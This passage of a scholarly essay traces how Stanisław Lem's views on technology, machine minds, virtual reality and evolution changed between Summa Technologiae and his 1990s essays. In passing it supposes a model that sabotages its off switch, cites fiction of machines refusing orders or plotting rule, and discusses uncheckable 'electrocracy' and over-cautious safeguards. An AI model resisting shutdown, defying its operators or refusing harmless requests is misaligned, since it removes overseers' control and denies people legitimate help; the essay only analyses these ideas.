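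This means Lem can't avoid Searle's argument by denying that the room could talk. Searle's critics can still reply that the person and the 405 billion numbers together understand Chinese.

### Speech as proof of a mind

As Picha reads the 1964 Summa, Lem thought that a machine was really conscious if nobody could tell it from a person in unrestricted conversation. He also thought consciousness came in degrees. If someone disconnected the machine's elements one by one, its consciousness would fade, as a patient's does in a progressive brain disease.

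By the 1990s Lem was less sure. Picha finds several places in the late essays where Lem no longer thinks copying human speech is enough to credit a machine with a mind. Picha refers to two passages without quoting them, one only a few pages after the retelling test. In the preface to Lem's essays, Jarzębski grants that machines are getting close to passing the Turing test, but sees no sign that anyone will soon build one with consciousness, a sense of self and a will. He writes that more computing power will not close the gap, because the difference is one of quality. This is Jarzębski's summary, and it is firmer than anything Picha attributes to Lem.

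In the remarks Borkowski reports, Lem is more hopeful about machines handling language than about machines having feelings. Human languages depend on context, and in "Phantomatics II" Lem suggests giving machines an enormous memory that context would activate. In "Tertium Comparationis" he writes that computers, which are rigid and context-free, will some day have to become more human in this respect. These remarks have held up well, since language models owe much of their fluency to their use of context. But in the follow-up volume *Bomba megabitowa*, Lem also wrote that an "icy" intelligence could hardly become an analogue of human intelligence. He considered emotional life, including reactions to threats, rebellion and dreams, extremely hard to simulate.

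"Artificial Non-Intelligence" seems to belong to the same line of thought, though scholars describe very little of it. Borkowski cites the essay once for a wasp whose young feed on a grasshopper, and once on whether automata could have instincts and a will. Lem probably used the wasp as an example of behaviour that looks clever but needs no intelligence, which would be the same point Searle made about computers.

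No test of behaviour can settle whether a machine is conscious. Once someone describes the behaviour that would count as proof, an engineer can train a machine to produce it. A model that retells a story perfectly and sabotages its off switch may or may not understand the story or fear being switched off. Its statements about itself are also weak evidence, because it learned from the writing of people who do understand and fear things. Searle thought the answer lay in the causal powers of the brain, and Lem looked to instincts produced by evolution, but neither gives a way to check whether a machine has an equivalent.

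### A machine that might not serve

The clearest warning about AI in the book is by Jarzębski, who doubts that machine intelligence could sort the flood of information. He says nobody knows whether engineers can give a machine good sense rather than just computing power, or whether a machine with good sense would want to serve people in the way they expect.

Lem's own words support the first worry, at least indirectly. The computer in his opening essay can diagnose a disease, yet nothing matters to it, not even its own destruction. According to Borkowski, Lem observes in "Languages and Codes" that people are inclined to pass the growing effort of thinking to machines. Together, these remarks suggest a society that leaves its decisions to highly skilled devices that lack judgement. This danger doesn't depend on whether the devices are conscious, and their fluency makes it worse because people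 tend to trust fluent language.

Lem's fiction offers the best evidence on the second worry, and it is mixed. Sobota (2023), in *Zwierciadło człowieczeństwa*, describes an early story, "The Friend" (1959), in which a vast electronic brain uses a man as an extra sense organ. In "The Inquest" (1968), an android plans to rule humanity. The computers in *Golem XIV* are not hostile, but they are useless to the American military, which builds them as strategists. One refuses to work with a general after assessing his intelligence, and its successor prefers philosophy. Golem XIV has no interest in power, so the novel's fictional narrator thinks that machines like it pose no threat of taking over.

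Lem thought that politics might prevent anyone from building such a machine. In a passage from *Bomba megabitowa* that Borkowski quotes, he says that no one in power really wants an intellect that is too wise. Democratic politicians would fear that it might seduce their voters, and dictators would fear that it might undermine them. His guess looks wrong, because large companies now decide how AI develops, as Wojewoda points out, and they have strong commercial reasons to make it cleverer.

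Lem's most practical remark about safety predates these essays. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov had imagined robots with built-in laws against harming people. In a study of science fiction that Sobota quotes, Lem objects that a robot with very strong moral safeguards would usually freeze, because in a complicated situation almost any action carries some moral risk. Nobody wants a robot that stands still in an emergency, so its designer would eventually have to loosen the safeguards. Developers of language models face a mild form of this problem, since a model that refuses every request that could be misused also refuses many harmless ones.

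## What changed since Summa Technologiae

In the Summa, Lem drafted a law against machines that nobody can check. Thirty years later he was writing about thieves and burglars on computer networks. His readers disagree about whether he had changed his mind or was only describing a world in which his ideas had become real.

### Machines nobody can check

The fourth chapter of the Summa has sections on the intelligence amplifier, Lem's term for a machine that reasons far beyond human ability, and on the dangers of "electrocracy", or rule by electronic machines. Lem expected machines to manage production, trade, distribution and research. In the passages Brzostek quotes, these local coordinators need others above them to coordinate a whole country or continent, and their decisions may well conflict. Lem therefore formulates a rule for the future that forbids building or using a coordinating machine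 that processes too much information for its human controller to judge the results on their merits.

The rule would be hard to follow. An amplifier is worth building only if it finds answers that people could not, and the better it does this, the less its controller can judge them. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as the factors of a large number. An economic plan for a continent is hard to check because nobody can repeat the same years with another plan to see whether it would have worked better. A government that followed the rule might also fall behind one that ignored it.

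This worry is much weaker in the passages scholars quote from the late essays. Apart from drug-resistant microbes and nuclear energy's threats to the biosphere, the harms in the title essay come from people who bomb, steal or drug themselves with entertainment. Brzostek has the impression that the late Lem works out where a technology might lead mainly to show how people will misuse it through pride, arrogance or ignorance. Even when Lem remarks that people like to pass the effort of thinking to machines, he is complaining about the people. The doubt about whether a machine intellect would serve anyone as expected comes from Jarzębski's preface.

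Lem was still discussing the subject in May 2000, in an interview that the critic Przemysław Czapliński quotes in *Stanisław Lem – spirala pesymizmu* (2001). Lem says that robots are making better robots and processors are designing better processors. He adds that nobody can stop this and that everyone wants to rush ahead without knowing where. In 1964 he had wanted a person to check each machine's results, but by 2000 he saw nobody in charge of the process.

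### Too few scientists

Lem proposed information breeding because he thought scientific information was growing so fast that science would one day run out of people to recruit. In the Summa, he calls this the "megabit bomb" or the information barrier. Czapliński points out that in 1964 the bomb meant a stoppage rather than an explosion, because science could no longer absorb what it had found. Some made-up figures show why Lem thought the barrier was unavoidable. If one person in a thousand is a scientist, and the number of scientists doubles every fifteen years while the population stays the same, everyone will be a scientist after ten doublings, or 150 years.

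His solution was to automate the work, as Majewski (2018) explains in *Between an Animal and a Machine*, a study of Lem's early theoretical books. A fertilised egg is far simpler than the animal that grows from it, but it contains instructions for development. Lem wondered whether engineers could build some scientific information into a chemical system, along with similar instructions, so that the pieces of information would combine and grow into a "mature organism" that was a theory. Chemical reactions would replace reasoning. In nature, selection determines whether a genetic code is "true", because an organism built on bad instructions dies, and Lem thought the language of a theory could work the same way.

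Majewski objects that the process would still produce only a theory, this time encoded in lumps of matter. Scientists would have to decipher it, so the shortage of scientists would return at the last step. Testing is an even bigger difficulty. Evolution had billions of years, and its failures died out. A theory about metals has to be tested in experiments on metals, and someone has to build the apparatus.

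By 1976, in his preface to the German edition of the Summa, Lem was putting the idea forward modestly. He describes evolution as the breeding of tested information over billions of years and asks whether the same method could produce any kind of knowledge, but adds that this is only a question, not a task he is setting. The second of his two late essays on the subject has a question mark in its title, which may be a sign of doubt, though Jarzębski does not report what Lem concluded in either essay.

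Jarzębski shows that the information problem Lem described had changed. In 1964 Lem feared that there would be too few researchers for all the valuable information, while in the 1990s he complained that worthless information was reaching everybody. A machine that bred new theories would not help with the later problem.

### Phantomatics and its customers

Lem's closest prediction of an actual product was phantomatics. Majewski distinguishes peripheral phantomatics, which sends artificial signals to the senses as a headset and gloves do, from central phantomatics, which stimulates the brain directly. Lem asks how someone inside a perfect illusion could find out that it was one. Asking other people is no use, because they may be part of the illusion and every question gives the machine more information. The only possible test is to check some private detail, such as a broken appliance at home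 that nobody else knows about.

Lem concludes that a phantomatic world is one of total solitude. He also imagines everyone on a planet moving into such worlds for good, while automatic devices keep their bodies alive. That civilisation would last one generation. He calls this a pleasant kind of suicide and therefore considers it impossible.

Lem already warned in the Summa, in a sentence Brzostek quotes, that phantomatics (his term for virtual reality) could become a real threat and a social plague, though he added that this is true of every technology to some degree. He had tried out the idea earlier in fiction, where, according to Przekrój's *Lematrix*, it usually had a much darker side. He also suspected that people would use it mainly for pleasure.

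When virtual reality arrived, Lem first treated it as proof that he had been right. Later, in an essay in the late collection, he admitted that he had "sinned with triumphalism". The existing equipment was far cruder than the phantomatics he had imagined, and he likened the difference to that between the steam-powered three-wheeler Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built in 1769 and a new Mercedes.

Early users of virtual reality behaved more or less as Lem had suspected. Brázda (2021), in *Kybernétův skeptický stín*, an article on why Lem gave up fiction, says that Lem had imagined visits to important periods of history, heroic deeds and adventures, but that the early uses leaned towards sex and brutality. Lem's opinion of phantomatics hardly changed between the two books, but in the 1990s he could observe what people did with even a poor version of it.

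### From rebuilt brains to brain chips

In the Summa, Lem also considers changing the brain itself, which he calls cerebromatics. A man in a phantomatic machine can play Napoleon, but he remains himself and will play the part badly if he doesn't know how an emperor receives an ambassador. Cerebromatics would alter his neural network until he had a different personality. Lem concludes that even this could not turn a Mr Smith into Napoleon. As Majewski explains, Lem thought a person's identity depends on historical and social circumstances as well as what happens in the mind.

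The brain chips of the 1990s were a more modest idea, meant to support a brain rather than replace its owner's personality. Jarzębski says in the preface to Lem's essays that Lem was cautious about the chances of this too, though Jarzębski himself considers such chips a rather clever way around the division between machine thinking and biological thinking. In 1964 Lem doubted that a surgeon could make one person into another, and in the 1990s he doubted that an implant would be much help.

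### Evolution as a rival and as a standard

Lem's view of evolution changed more clearly. He once described the theme of the Summa as a call to catch up with nature and even overtake it, and admitted that this sounded rather amusing. The last chapter, titled "A Lampoon of Evolution", includes plans for reconstructing the human being. Majewski reads the whole treatise as a utopian project in which people take control of their own evolution.

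In the late essays, according to Jarzębski, Lem expects artificial creations to overtake nature later than he once did. He may also increasingly doubt that machine intelligence will ever be a continuation of human reason. In his stories, Lem had joked that people were soft, doughy and watery compared with robots of metal and crystal. Now he argues that water is an especially good medium for processing information, so a living body can support a mind at least as well as a microprocessor can. Water probably suits this purpose because huge numbers of molecules can react in a solution at the same time. In 1994 the American computer scientist Leonard Adleman used this property to solve a small route-finding puzzle with DNA in a test tube.

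Lem already ranked nature above engineering in 1964, when he wrote that life's technology was, at least for now, "far ahead of us". In the 1976 preface, he wrote that the most important thing to copy from evolution is its way of gathering knowledge, not its particular designs. He still ranked nature higher in the 1990s, but he was much less sure that engineers would ever overtake it.

### The quarrel with Kołakowski

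The size of this change depends partly on what kind of book the Summa is. The Polish philosopher Leszek Kołakowski reviewed it in the literary monthly *Twórczość* in November 1964. According to Majewski, he praised its remarkable intellectual qualities but called Lem a brilliant ideologist of technocracy, meaning someone convinced that technology can solve every real human problem. He also made fun of the distance between Lem's visions of travel between galaxies and life in communist Poland, where people in Warsaw dreamed of a telephone line to the suburbs that worked without interruption and razor blades that actually shaved.

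Lem replied in the journal *Studia Filozoficzne* that he was an ideologist only in the sense that a man in a dinghy in the middle of the sea is one, because the man knows his journey will end badly unless he makes the best use of his oars, sail and mast. Lem had repeated that the only cure for technology was another technology because he believed it was true, not because he was enthusiastic about it. This answers the charge of enthusiasm well, but it doesn't answer Kołakowski's main charge, because Lem still expected the solution to come from technology.

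The quarrel resumed in 1991, after Kołakowski reprinted the review in a book of essays. In "Thirty Years Later", an article made up of about half excerpts from the Summa, Lem argued that virtual reality had fulfilled his predictions about phantomatics, which Kołakowski had dismissed as fiction. He also accused Kołakowski of never bothering to learn about technical progress. Kołakowski replied in a mocking letter that he had meant the review mostly as praise, and that Lem seemed hurt because humanity did not admire him enough. Electronic Book Review's *From Virtual Reality to Phantomatics and Back* agrees with Lem that he had clearly anticipated the recent talk of virtual reality.

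Majewski thinks the whole conflict came from a misunderstanding, since Kołakowski never condemned the book completely. Lem was right that phantomatics was more than a fairy tale, even if he later admitted how far the real machines fell short of it. But a working headset does not show that technology can solve human problems, so it has little bearing on Kołakowski's charge of technocracy. The late essays are a better defence because in them Lem rejects the hope that some instrument could improve human nature, although by then he was close to agreeing with Kołakowski.

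### Was the pessimism new?

Jarzębski considers the Summa a basically optimistic book, in which Lem tacitly assumed that human culture would develop fairly harmoniously and that societies would be able to make good use of inventions. In the late essays, Lem describes the real world, where inventions reach people who are not prepared for them, harming individuals and changing social life in ways that are hard to foresee. The trouble arises because people readily accept new technology and then use it badly, not because conservatives reject it.

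In Jarzębski's reading, Lem gave more weight to ethics because his situation had changed. In 1964 hardly anyone could test his speculations. By the 1990s they could be compared with actual experiments and products, and some scientists said his work had inspired them, so he felt more responsible for what he wrote. Jarzębski therefore sees the change as a move from abstract projects to their practical use, where Lem met resistance from both matter and people, rather than as a complete retreat from his old ideas.

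This explanation fits phantomatics very well, but it has a weakness. Majewski observes that Lem says almost nothing in the Summa about how great technical changes would affect society, culture and politics. He suggests that Lem avoided the subject because predictions about society could have got him into trouble with the censors, and because he probably thought that social change followed no rules. If so, Lem left the question out rather than assuming that societies would cope well, and the omission is poor evidence of optimism.

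Brzostek finds this scepticism almost from the start, quoting a 1954 newspaper column in which Lem writes that every step forward usually brings some unknown inconvenience, threat or evil. The opening chapter of the Summa is even better evidence. Lem writes there that almost every technology is two-edged, and gives the example of the scythes that the Hittites fixed to the wheels of their war chariots. He says that people almost never know exactly what they are doing. As knowledge grows, he adds, unpleasant surprises may become rarer but can also become nearly apocalyptic, since anyone who learned to light and extinguish stars could also destroy inhabited planets.

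The 1954 column is weaker evidence than it looks, because a committed communist could believe that every advance brings new troubles and still expect history to end well. The passages from the Summa don't have this problem. The column's title, "The Unity of Opposites", is a stock phrase of Marxist philosophy, and Lem attributes the dark side of progress there to "dialectical" connections between social changes. Czapliński counts Lem's fiction of the early 1950s as utopian, since technology in it serves people well as long as they have the right ideology.

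Czapliński is the harshest of these readers, but his best-known complaint applies to this book only indirectly. He writes that the pessimism in Lem's latest books is sometimes predictable and not very convincing, and he names *Sex Wars*, *Bomba megabitowa*, *Okamgnienie* and *Świat na krawędzi*, but not the Polish original of *Die Technologiefalle*. Several pages later he includes it in the same final phase of Lem's work, which he calls catastrophist and says began with the novel *Fiasco* (1987).

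Czapliński places the Summa in an earlier, anti-utopian phase of Lem's work. He argues that anti-utopians and catastrophists both see disaster ahead, but anti-utopians believe people can still prevent it. In Czapliński's account, Lem could warn against research projects in 1964 because they had not begun. By the 1990s cloning and genetic engineering were already happening, so Lem turned from a futurologist into a moralist who explained the consequences.

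Czapliński also explains well why the late books can sound monotonous. In his fiction, Lem gave strong arguments to aliens, robots and supercomputers that disagreed with him and with each other. In the columns he speaks only for himself, and Czapliński compares the result to an old uncle's monologue whose main point is "didn't I tell you?" This is a fair criticism of the writing, but it does not show that the warnings are wrong.

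Brázda cites a text from 1973 in which Lem already says that he has lost his bearings in the growing mass of information about the world and can no longer write books like *Solaris*. In 1992 Lem attributed another silence to a sense of futility. He found himself both for and against many public questions (he opposed censorship, for example, but would still have banned certain texts), and his opinions did not influence any decision. Brázda attributes Lem's melancholy mainly to progress that was speeding up, could not be stopped, and brought good and evil together, and less to the vulgar uses of virtual reality.

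### A new opinion or a new subject?

On risk, Lem's late essays contradict little in the Summa, which suggests that his subject changed more than his opinion. He called technology two-edged in 1964 and again in 1995, in almost the same words. He feared that phantomatics might become a plague before anyone could buy it. By 1976 many futurologists had moved from promising abundance to predicting the end of the world, but Lem left the Summa unchanged and wrote that it was neither a confession of faith in a splendid future nor a forecast of doom.

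Lem's earlier writing, however, is more hopeful about remedies than the title essay. In the opening chapter of the Summa, he says that he does not trust promises made in the name of humanism, and that only another technology helps against a technology. He hopes that people will use their growing knowledge of their own dangerous tendencies. In an essay included in his *Dialogues*, he suggests that engineers might make technology serve morality by building what he calls chokes on evil into the structures of society. In the title essay, he writes that reality contradicts such hopes every time, and Brzostek quotes no remedy from that essay.

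Lem began to lose confidence before he had virtual reality or the public Internet to complain about. He described his disorientation in 1973, and in 1987 he published *Fiasco*, in which human beings destroy a planet because its inhabitants will not talk to them. The new products therefore cannot fully explain his pessimism, though they gave him examples for it. His view that technology was dangerous had not changed, but he had lost confidence that people could control it.
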